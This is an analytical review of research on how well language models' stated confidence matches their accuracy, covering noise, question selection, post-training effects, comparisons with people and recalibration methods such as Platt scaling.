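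The first step depends on how researchers measure confidence. Michael and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for every model except o3, and that setting hides most of the variation between repeated answers. Sampling errors also matter if confidence is measured as the agreement between repeated answers. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) derives errors that make one estimate of confidence too high and another too low, and that shrink only with the square root of the number of samples. For instance, if a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common one will make up about 62% of the samples on average when there are ten, and 54% when there are a hundred.

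Selection is easy to model when researchers drew the questions at random from a defined domain, since *k* is then 1. For a test with adversarial filtering, they would also need a sample of the rejected questions, to compare how often the filter kept questions the model gets right with how often it kept questions the model gets wrong. If those rejected questions are unpublished, it is more honest to show the benchmark for several values of *k* than to choose the one that fits.

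Documentation can reveal problems other than filtering. Michael and colleagues had models judge supplied answers, and told each model in the prompt that it had written the answer itself. For a model that usually gets 80% of such questions right and treats the prompt as true, 80% would be a reasonable starting confidence, but only 52% of the supplied answers were correct. For that model, the prompt has the same effect as selection with a *k* of 3.7, because the starting odds are 4 to 1 while the actual odds are roughly even.

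The main weakness of this version is that the measured noise leaves out errors the model makes every time, so the benchmark is stricter than Dorst's. A model could fall below it without a general tendency toward high confidence. To check for such a tendency, researchers could repeat the comparison on random samples from many unrelated domains. Mean confidence above the benchmark in most domains would suggest a bias.

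## What experiments on language models show under each benchmark

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six question sets. Their nine-point gap between confidence and accuracy is an average of very different results. The table gives the mean over the models for each set. The last column shows the *k* that would make a calibrated model produce these results, calculated as if every answer had the average confidence.

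| Question set | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence gap | *k* needed to explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from the LSAT, a law school entrance test | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25 points | 3.7 |
| Judging supplied answers (HaluEval) | 68.9% | 52.1% | +17 points | 2.0 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10 points | 2.7 |
| Age at death (LifeEval) | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7 points | – |
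| Science trivia (SciQ) | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5 points | 0.4 |
| Reading questions from the SAT, a college entrance test | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12 points | 0.3 |

(Weighted by the number of questions, these figures give 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both are lower than the 88% and 79% that Michael and colleagues report for the whole study, but the gap is the same.)

Compared with perfect calibration, the models are overconfident on four sets and underconfident on two. A rational but noisy estimator could also deviate from perfect calibration on these sets, so whether the models are overconfident or underconfident by that standard depends on the details of each set.

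The HaluEval prompt falsely told the models that they had written the answers, which might justify high confidence. But each question came with a passage to check the answer against. OpenAI's o3 had a mean confidence of 53.8%, close to the 52.1% of answers that were correct, while Claude Sonnet 4's was 95.7%. The passages evidently contained enough information for o3, at least, to avoid overconfidence despite the false statement.

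On the logic puzzles, seven models got between 29% and 45% right, with mean confidence between 64% and 90%. The other four got at least 95% right, so errors in the official answers can't explain the low scores. Llama 3.1 8B did worst, with 88.8% confidence and 33.7% accuracy. On the 86 puzzles left after data cleaning, luck has a standard deviation of about 3 points. Picking the highest of five noisy estimates could add about 10 points to confidence, given the 9-point noise that Xia and colleagues found when they reworded requests for confidence. Selection would need a *k* of about 16 to explain the whole gap, and the puzzles were written for human applicants, not to defeat language models. Most of this gap is therefore overconfidence by either standard.

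The underconfidence on the reading questions is also too large for noise to explain. Errors with a standard deviation of 9 points can lower mean confidence by at most 3.6 points at the top of the scale, but the gap was 12 points.

### A test with known probabilities

LifeEval, the test in which models guess a person's age at death, removes most of the usual excuses. Each question gives the person's sex and minimum age, and the model states the probability that its guess is within a radius of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. If it guesses age *k* with a radius of *r* years, the true probability from US life tables is

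$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

where *Sᵢ* is the chance that someone who has reached the stated minimum age survives to age *i*, and *qᵢ* is the chance of dying at that age. Accuracy is the average of these probabilities, so it contains no luck. Even the best possible guesses would average only 56.8%.

| Radius | Mean confidence | True probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
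| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

The overall gap of 7 points means little because the mix of radii is arbitrary. A test with only 20-year questions would make the models look underconfident. The results at each radius are more informative. Each question stated the radius, so the models could tell which questions were hard, unlike the ideal observer in the moving-dots task. Grouping the answers by radius uses only information the models had, so a rational estimator without noise should be perfectly calibrated at every radius, and the two standards nearly coincide.

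The problem with the models' confidence is visible even without the life tables. A one-year radius covers three ages, so 34.2% confidence amounts to an average 11.4% chance of death at each age. A 20-year radius adds 38 ages, which share another 46.3%, or about 1.2% each. If a model makes roughly the same guess at both radii, its numbers imply that death is about nine times as likely at an age within a year of its guess as at one of the other 38. The true ratio, calculated the same way, is about 1.5.

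The models differed widely:

| | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 3.7 points | 15.0 points |
| Hard-easy coefficient | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidences that were multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The hard-easy coefficient measures how much overconfidence grows as the best attainable probability falls. For a model that guesses about as well as possible, the coefficient is 0 if confidence falls as much as that probability does and 1 if confidence doesn't change. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. Claude Haiku 3, whose mean confidence was 79.8%, scored 0.996, so its confidence hardly depended on difficulty.

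Reasoning models might owe their advantage to having memorized the life tables, but memorization isn't necessary for good calibration on this task. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' written reasoning for signs of memorization. It found strong evidence in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 50.1% of o3's, but in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 answers. On the 692 answers with no evidence at all, Sonnet 3.7 still had a hard-easy coefficient of 0.177 and an ECE of 3.7 points. It's less clear that reasoning explains the advantage, since the reasoning and chat groups contain different models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which counted as a chat model, had a hard-easy coefficient of 0.192.

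### Whether insensitivity to difficulty is noise

Michael and colleagues attribute the models' hard-easy effect to noise, but they also write that confidence responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. These are different explanations, because noise scatters a model's reports around the right value and should leave the average at each radius roughly correct, while insensitivity to difficulty changes that average.

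Noise can still raise the average near the bottom of the scale, because reports can't go below zero. But the effect is small. Suppose the rational confidence is 9.6%, the errors are normally distributed, and any report below 0 or above 100% moves to the nearest end:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Mean report |
|---|---|
| 9 points (rewording the request for confidence) | 10.3% |
| 14 points (the estimate for people by Juslin and colleagues) | 11.6% |
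| 95 points | 34.2% |

With noise of 95 points, 46% of the reports would be exactly 0% and 17% would be exactly 100%. If the model instead redrew values outside the scale until it got one within it, the noise would still have to be about 40 points. Noise of 9 points would lower 92.0% by only about one point, but the models' reports were 11.5 points too low.

A better version of the noise explanation is that a model can't reliably turn "within 1 year" into a probability and allows for this by staying close to its usual level of confidence. Moore and Healy's model of quiz scores works this way. Between the shortest and longest radius, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points and confidence by 46, so the models would have to give their own calculation a weight of only about 56%. That weight might be sensible for someone who can't do the calculation, but a rough idea of how widely ages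 at death vary is enough to see that a three-year window will usually miss, and Sonnet 3.7 came close to the right probabilities without any sign of using the tables.

R*, the stand-in for rational confidence introduced earlier, gives the same result. R* is the share of right answers among all the answers a model gives in the same internal state. If that state reflects the radius, which a model surely reads, R* averages 9.6% on the one-year questions. Confidence of 34.2% is too high by this standard, whether or not the model can do the arithmetic.

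Insensitivity to difficulty should therefore be called a systematic error rather than noise, because it doesn't average out and anyone who knows the radius can predict its direction. It differs from a uniform bias toward high confidence because it makes the models too cautious on easy questions. Chat models show both the insensitivity and the bias, since their confidence hardly changes with difficulty and is 14 points too high on average.

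### Comparisons with people

A year earlier, Xu, Wen and colleagues had found a similar pattern in GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B (*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, 2025). They used multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95% on high-school biology to 35% on expert chemistry, but its stated confidence fell by only about 8 to 14 points, judging by its calibration errors. People's scores in Moore and Healy's experiment fell by 8.2 questions out of ten between the easy and hard quizzes, and their estimates fell by 7.1. The comparison is loose because the questions were different and the people were estimating totals.

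Asking for confidence before the model answers makes a large difference to calibration. In Xu and colleagues' method, the model reads ten questions and estimates how many it could get right, then answers them in a separate conversation. Across the nine combinations of subject and level, average ECE fell from 23 to 13 points for GPT-4o and from 33 to 14 for Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper's table has the two models' averages switched. But confidence became too low on some easy sets. On college biology, for example, Llama 3 70B's ECE rose from 1 to 17 points.

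On 100 questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o had a mean confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 31% with the usual request. When it was asked for its confidence separately, its mean confidence was 25% and its accuracy was 36%. (The reported ECE of 6 points for the second method must be a mistake, since ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which is 11 points here.) SimpleQA's filter can explain the low accuracy but not the 62-point difference in confidence, because both requests used the same questions. The model evidently had some information about how hard the questions were, but didn't use it when it had just answered them.

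Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks to compare them more directly. In the first of five studies, both predicted every American football game over about ten weeks of a season, so the games could not have been chosen for their surprising results. People expected to get 58.7% right and got 60.6%. ChatGPT-3.5 expected 67.1% and got 66.4%, while Google's Bard expected 65.7% and got 56.7%. With 150 games, the percentage correct varies by luck with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so Bard's gap suggests overconfidence and the other two are consistent with perfect calibration.

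Another study used 22 trivia questions with two options each. Participants predicted their score before the main round and estimated it again afterward:

| | Right answers | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 |

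Cash and colleagues had each chatbot take the test 100 times and treated the runs as separate participants. This makes the gaps look much more certain than they are, because all 100 runs used the same 22 questions. If a rational estimator expected 17.2 right answers and gave the same answers in every run, luck in the questions alone would give its score a standard deviation of about 1.9 answers. ChatGPT-4o's shortfall of 3.4 is then less than two standard deviations. The case that it is overconfident is stronger because it also overestimated its score on 30 questions about life at an unnamed university, where it estimated 22.9 right answers and got 16.3.

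The clearest failure was in a drawing game. On average, Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40. The drawings may have been unusually hard for the model, but it had already received feedback on five practice drawings and had presumably got nearly all of them wrong. It therefore had evidence that it was bad at the game, but its confidence still rose. People's estimates, by contrast, moved slightly toward their actual scores after they played.

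Cash and colleagues made 24 comparisons of how far chatbots' and people's estimated scores were from their actual scores. The chatbots were more accurate than people in 13, equally accurate in 4 and less accurate in 7. These averages favor the chatbots somewhat, since one model's runs vary less than different people do. The more useful result is that Claude Sonnet was underconfident on the same trivia on which ChatGPT and Gemini looked overconfident. Question selection could produce this difference only if it happened to favor questions that ChatGPT and Gemini got wrong without also favoring those that Claude Sonnet got wrong.

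### Designs with a known average

A debate has one winner, so the two sides' chances of winning add up to 100%. If both sides are calibrated, their confidence must average 50% over many debates, whatever the topics. Checking this average doesn't require a representative question set or a record of who won.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, used this idea with ten models and six policy topics. The models wrote three speeches each and privately stated their chance of winning after each speech. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four versions:

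| Version | Confidence after first speech | Confidence after last speech |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| A model against its copy | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| A model against its copy, told that its chance was 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| A model against its copy, with both sides' confidence made public | 63.5% | 74.2% |

Unbiased noise can't explain these averages. In the second version, the standard deviation of opening confidence was 15 points, so the average of 120 reports had a standard error of 1.4 points, and 64.1% is ten standard errors above 50%. The limits of the scale can't explain them either, because 50% is equally far from both ends. The models were overconfident by either standard, though not all equally, and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 43% against its own copy.

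The rise in confidence during the debates is a separate fault. Good arguments should raise a coherent estimator's confidence in some debates and the opponent's arguments should lower it in others, but the average shouldn't change. If a rise were predictable, the estimator would already have reason to be more confident. Yet confidence rose by 7 to 11 points in every version, including the one in which the models were told that the odds were even.

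Prasad and Nguyen also report that both sides ended with at least 75% confidence in 61.7% of the debates between different models. They call this logically impossible, which is too strong. Each side wrote its last speech without seeing the other's, and two people with different information can both reasonably expect to win. But calibration limits how often it can happen. Claims of at least 75% have to come true at least 75% of the time, and when both sides make one, only half of the claims can be right. Let *f* be the share of debates in which both sides make such a claim. Even if exactly one side makes it in all the others and is always right,

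$$\frac{f + (1-f)}{2f + (1-f)} = \frac{1}{1+f} \ge 0.75$$

so *f* can be at most one third. The models' 61.7% is almost twice that.

Researchers can also set the right average themselves by choosing the tasks. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine programming jobs, chosen so that each model could do half of them. A model earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure, and it could decline any job. On the first job, a high estimate might be reasonable, because the model didn't know how the researchers had chosen the tasks. By the ninth, it had seen the results of all the jobs it had accepted, but every model's average estimate was still above 50%. Several Claude Sonnet models did learn to decline more jobs and made larger profits. Barkan and colleagues found the models' decisions roughly rational given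 their estimates, so the poor results came mainly from estimates that were too high.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a question with the same answer, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the models' stated confidence was 18 points higher when the answer appeared to be their own. Confidence on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high" was 27 points higher. For GPT-5.2, the two differences were 11 and 22 points.

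Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. A rational estimator might also show some of it on multiple-choice questions. The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so three of the four answers attributed to the model were wrong. A model that usually gets 75% of such questions right, and believes what the prompt implies, has reason to start at 75% confidence in whichever option it sees. Its confidence would then add up to 300% over four separate conversations, without any error in reasoning. The actual totals were between 198% and 315% when the options were presented as the model's answers, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. A model that knows the subject should be able to reject the wrong options, so this explains only part of the excess over 100%.

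The results from the tests without answer options are harder to excuse. In those tests, the models appear to have judged answers they had generated themselves, so attributing the answers to the user was false. The false attribution still lowered confidence and improved calibration, with ECE falling by 6 to 18 points on average, depending on the question set and how the researchers measured confidence. It should not help a model that is already calibrated. Together with the results of Xu and colleagues, this suggests that having given an answer raises a model's confidence by more than the answer warrants.

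### The effect of post-training

Developers first train a language model to continue text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which is called post-training. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 was an early source for the finding that base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training makes them worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues checked this on MMLU with token probabilities:

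| Model | Accuracy, base and post-trained | ECE, base and post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8%, 69.1% | 6.6, 16.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0%, 79.3% | 5.7, 10.9 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7%, 73.0% | 4.3, 24.2 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4%, 83.2% | 4.0, 13.7 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5%, 58.1% | 6.2, 42.1 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0%, 74.5% | 10.3, 24.5 points |

Both versions of a model answered the same questions, and accuracy went up, so neither luck nor selection can explain why calibration got so much worse. Token probabilities also have almost no sampling noise. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but an error of 42 points at 58% accuracy is possible only if Gemma 3 4B put nearly all the probability on the option it chose. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) likewise found that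 confidence moved further above accuracy in every language tested, including those unlikely to appear in the post-training data.

Part of the effect comes from the chat format, which wraps the question in markers for a user and an assistant. Using the post-trained models without this format reduced the average ECE by 2.7 points, much less than the 13.1 points that post-training added by itself.

One explanation is that post-training rewards confident answers. A 2025 study by Jixuan Leng and others, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that the reward models used in this training tend to favor confident responses whether or not they are correct. Another explanation, given in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), is that benchmarks encourage guessing by giving no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. But a model could guess and still state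 a low confidence, so this scoring can't be the whole explanation.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took a version of Qwen3 4B whose training had ended with reinforcement learning and restored much of the calibration it had lost by training it further on examples of correct answers and self-evaluations. If the model's high confidence simply reflected its evidence, its calibration probably wouldn't depend so much on the last stage of training.

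In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. The models' confidence tracked their accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but in other domains it tracked how consistent their answers were. A model trained this way can recognize when its answer would vary between attempts, but it may remain confident in a mistake it makes every time.

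### Models released in 2026

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Results for newer ones are mixed, and several models are still far too confident.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave confidence between 90% and 100% for almost all its answers. In one condition, the 123 answers in this range had a mean confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Chance has a standard deviation of about 1 point here, far less than the gap of 15.6 points. Noise makes the highest reports too high when they are selected from a wide spread, but nearly all of the model's reports were in this range. A calibrated model would need a *k* of about 13 to show the same result, which would require very strong selection. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with a much smaller open model on 300 questions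 that required several steps. Gemini was more accurate but worse calibrated, with an average calibration error of 25 points against the smaller model's 13, and it was overconfident at every step.

The largest gap is in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its mean estimate was 61.7%, and it settled 10.3%. A calibrated estimator stays calibrated when it picks questions by its own confidence, but a noisy one will mostly pick questions it has overrated. If the model's real chance was about 10% on most conjectures, errors of 20 or 30 points that varied between conjectures could fill the list with overrated ones, even if its estimates were right on average over all the conjectures it considered. Sampling noise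 of a point or two would be too small to do this. Researchers would need the model's estimates for the conjectures it rejected to tell whether the cause is a general bias or large errors on particular conjectures.

Other results show much better calibration. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) measured stated confidence in 19 language models on 15 text-labeling tasks. Three Claude models had the lowest median ECEs, at 6.6 points for Opus 5, 7.3 for Fable 5.1 and 7.5 for Sonnet 5.

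In November 2026, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reported results for several of the newest models. They had to name the person who wrote a text, such as a story, a scientific paper or a Reddit comment. This is so hard that none of the models below was right more than 17% of the time:

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Wrong answers given at least 80% confidence, as a share of all answers |
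|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.9% | 16.9% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3% | 14.8% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% | 5.1% |

Four of the five models stated low confidence on this hard task, within 8 points of their accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly underconfident, whereas the hard-easy effect would suggest overconfidence. Its answers with a stated confidence of at least 25% were right 76% of the time, compared with about 52% for GPT-6.1 Sol and the two Gemini models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 38 points too confident on the same texts. The task's difficulty does little to justify this overconfidence, since the other models' confidence reflected that difficulty.

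## Which benchmark suits which purpose

Suppose a company lets a language model decide insurance claims. It gains $15 each time it acts on a right answer and loses $85 each time it acts on a wrong one. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, acting on it is worth on average

$$15p - 85(1-p) = 100p - 85$$

dollars. The company should therefore act only when *p* is above 85%, and pass the other claims to a person, which we can count as zero.

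An answer with a true 90% chance of being right would be worth $5 to the company. But the noisy rational estimator in the earlier three-level example got only 81% of its "90%" answers right, because some of them had warranted less confidence. At 81%, each answer costs the company $4 on average. The company expects to earn $1,500 from the 300 answers reported at 90% but loses $1,200. It would lose the same amount if the model had no noise but was nine points too confident.

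The main argument for judging models against perfect calibration is that users who act on a model's stated confidence need it to match the model's accuracy. If accuracy falls short, the harm to the user is the same whatever the cause.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, defend the same standard against Gigerenzer, who had argued that confidence in a single answer can't be compared with a frequency. They point out that most experiments told people to choose numbers matching the accuracy they expected, so anyone whose confidence is too high has either expected too much or misused the scale. They also object that Gigerenzer's position gives no reason to fault someone who is 99% sure of an event and 99% sure of its opposite. They add that people have to make decisions about single events, and give the example of a surgeon whose "99%" predictions, like those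 of the lawyer described earlier, come true only 75% of the time.

The surgeon example is convincing about what patients need, but less so about whether the surgeon was irrational. A surgeon could use the scale properly and still be wrong too often, like Georgie with her outdated textbook. Kahneman and Tversky themselves accept that deliberately choosing surprising questions can produce spurious overconfidence.

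Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, complained that psychologists who explain overconfidence by random error seem to use the word in a quite different sense from the researchers who first tried to explain it. This criticism, like the objection by Brenner and colleagues, applies to noise that only tilts the calibration curve, but not to noise that raises mean confidence on hard questions. The dispute over the word hardly matters to the insurance company. The company acts only on the highest confidence reports, so it loses money if accuracy falls short of them, even if the model is underconfident elsewhere.

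### How people use a model's confidence

People rely on answers that sound confident. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual participants hard geography questions and only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". The participants then chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. When the opening expressed near certainty, they relied on the model about 65% of the time.

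In a separate test on exam questions, GPT-4o got 11% of its strongly worded English answers wrong and 15% of its Japanese ones. Rathi and colleagues multiply each error rate by how often people relied on strongly worded answers in that language. They estimate that a person would rely on a wrong, strongly worded answer 7% of the time in English and 12% in Japanese. These estimates are rough because the error and reliance rates come from different questions. The same people relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, so hedging protected Japanese speakers less than one might expect. People relied on answers with no expression of confidence even more than on strongly worded ones. Models rarely mention their confidence unless asked, so most users may never benefit from a model's calibration.

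In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues matched the style of each explanation to the model's confidence. Users' confidence in the answers then came closer to the models' accuracy, and users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Steyvers and colleagues also found, in experiments with 301 people, that longer explanations made users more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

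The effect of an AI's certainty on people's confidence in their own decisions can be small. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated that confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it wasn't.

### Finding the cause of a deviation

The diagonal shows that something is wrong but not what to change. Different causes need different remedies, and a noisy rational benchmark helps to tell them apart:

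| Cause of the deviation | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random error between samples | The curve moves toward the diagonal when researchers average repeated reports | Average several samples |
| A general bias | Confidence stays too high after averaging, on random samples from many domains | Recalibrate |
| Information that the stated confidence doesn't reflect | A probe of the model's internal state predicts errors better than the stated confidence does | Take confidence from the internal state |
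| Selected questions | The deviation disappears on a random sample from the domain | Leave the model alone |

The third cause seems to be common. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but in a direction almost unrelated to the one that carries their stated confidence. Calibration error fell substantially when the researchers read the accuracy signal and adjusted the model's activity so that its stated confidence matched that signal.

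A benchmark of this kind is also fairer for comparing models that took different tests. Suppose model X is 80% confident and 50% accurate on a filtered test with a *k* of 4, while model Y is 80% confident and 70% accurate on a random sample. Measured from the diagonal, X is 30 points too confident and Y is 10 points too confident. But a calibrated model would also be 30 points too confident on X's test and would have no gap on Y's, so only Y's 10 points are unexplained.

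This comparison depends on an accurate estimate of *k*. If *k* were 2, a calibrated model would have a gap of 13 points on X's test, leaving 17 points unexplained, and X would again look worse than Y. A published comparison should show the result for a range of *k* values.

Comparisons with people need a similar adjustment because people's confidence is noisier. The noise in people's confidence is estimated at 14 points, which raises mean confidence by 5.6 points on two-option questions where the answerer is only guessing. The noise between a model's repeated answers is about 2 points, which would raise it by only 0.8. If mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 6 points for both a person and a model, noise could explain almost all of the person's gap but very little of the model's.

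### Whether noise excuses a model

Noise is a better excuse for overconfidence in a person than in a language model, because the model's developer can reduce the noise or correct for it. The developer can average several samples, or recalibrate by measuring how often answers at each confidence level are right on held-out questions and changing the reported numbers to match.

The Brier score shows how these remedies differ. It is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. If each group *b* contains answers with the same confidence, and *ā* is overall accuracy, the score splits into three parts:

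$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \bar a(1-\bar a)$$

Resolution measures how well the confidence levels separate answers that are likely to be right from answers that aren't. The last part depends only on accuracy. For the 900 answers in the three-level example, with the company's profit added:

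| Reports | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.0054 | 0.0024 | 0.1905 | −$1,200 |
| Recalibrated | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.1851 | $0 |
| With all the noise removed | 0 | 0.0150 | 0.1725 | $1,500 |
| 75% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | $0 |

The original reports have a worse Brier score than a model that gives 75% every time, although the judgment behind them is perfectly rational. Recalibration changes "90%" to 81%, so the company stops acting on those answers and stops losing money. But recalibration can't identify the 300 answers that warranted 90%, which are the ones worth acting on.

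Repeated sampling can identify them if the errors are independent. If the company asks the model twice for its confidence in each answer and acts only when both reports are 90%, it will act on 132 answers, of which 86% are right, and earn $120. With enough repetitions, its earnings approach the full $1,500. Noise can therefore explain the overconfidence without any bias in the model's judgment, but the developer is still responsible if they could have averaged the noise away at an acceptable cost. If the errors recur in every sample, the developer can only recalibrate or find a better signal.

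#### Methods of recalibration

The usual method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to held-out answers:

$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'} = a\,\log\frac{c}{1-c} + b$$

In the example, *a* = 0.36 and *b* = 0.65 turn 90% into 81%, 75% into 74% and 60% into 69%. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, leaves out *b*, so it cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below it. This limit matters for weak models that sound certain. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Gemma3-1B on one question set from 69 points to 26, and Platt scaling reduced it to 3. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls. It often matched Platt scaling on ECE, but it merged an average of 20 distinct confidence levels into about 5, leaving fewer places to set a threshold.

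None of these methods can move a right answer above a wrong one that had higher confidence. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) show how much this can matter. They compared the confidence that a small model stated with the output of a probe they had trained on its internal state. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

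| | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| ECE before recalibration | 7 points | 22 points |
| ECE after Platt scaling | 2 points or less | 0.6 points |
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Share of answers one could accept at 95% accuracy | 0% | 62% |

The stated confidence had an ECE about a third of the probe's, but it was useless for deciding which answers to accept. Its ECE was low mainly because it clustered around the model's overall accuracy of about 80%. The model has only two billion parameters, and over 98% of the questions came with a passage containing the answer, so stated confidence may be more informative in larger models. Some of the 2026 models described earlier stated much higher confidence in the answers they got right than in the ones they got wrong.

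### Whether recalibration survives new questions

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence to match its accuracy on the held-out questions, so the result also depends on how those questions were selected. Suppose a developer recalibrates a perfectly calibrated model on a filtered test with a *k* of 4. The model's "80%" answers are right half the time on that test, so the correction changes 80% to 50%. On ordinary questions, those answers are still right 80% of the time, so the model is now 30 points underconfident in them.

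Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found this kind of problem with two sets of math questions. Llama 3.1 8B got 82% of the easier set right and 35% of the harder one, and its token confidence in its answers was close to 100% on both. No single correction could suit both sets. The table shows how much ECE changed when they fitted a correction on one set and applied it to the other:

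| Model | Fitted on | Applied to | Isotonic regression | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Easier set | Harder set | −21 points | −8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harder set | Easier set | +19 points | +21 points |
| Qwen3 4B | Easier set | Harder set | −3 points | −5 points |
| Qwen3 4B | Harder set | Easier set | +24 points | −1 point |

A correction from the easier set improved calibration on the harder set but was too weak. A correction from the harder set usually made calibration on the easier set worse. Using another model's correction can be even worse. Qwen's correction raised Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) on the easier set by at least 46 points.

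The probe tested by Alves and Vermeersch kept much of its ability to rank answers on six new question sets, with an AUROC of 0.83. Its threshold didn't transfer as well. Answers that scored above 0.5 were 95% accurate on the original questions but 88% accurate on the new ones. Even with a new threshold chosen using the new answers, one could accept only 21% of them at 95% accuracy, partly because the model got fewer of these questions right.

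Other results are more encouraging, with improvements carrying over at least partly to new data. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a correction for confidence expressed in words reduced the average calibration error in all nine pairings of three training sets with three test sets. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that training a model's confidence on math also improved its calibration on science and trivia questions, but did not make it well calibrated there. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling removed only part of Mistral-7B's overconfidence on unfamiliar questions.

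The safest approach is to collect some labeled answers from the new domain. In *Pinocchio* (2026), about 100 were enough for Platt scaling to reduce ECE from 27 points to 5.

If nobody can label the answers, agreement between repeated answers can partly substitute for labels. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) samples two answers to each calibration question and records whether they agree. One agreement is weak evidence about a single question, but results from many questions show how confidence relates to consistency. The correction works only as well as consistency predicts accuracy, so a model that repeats the same mistake will still be too confident.

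### Guessing and honest confidence

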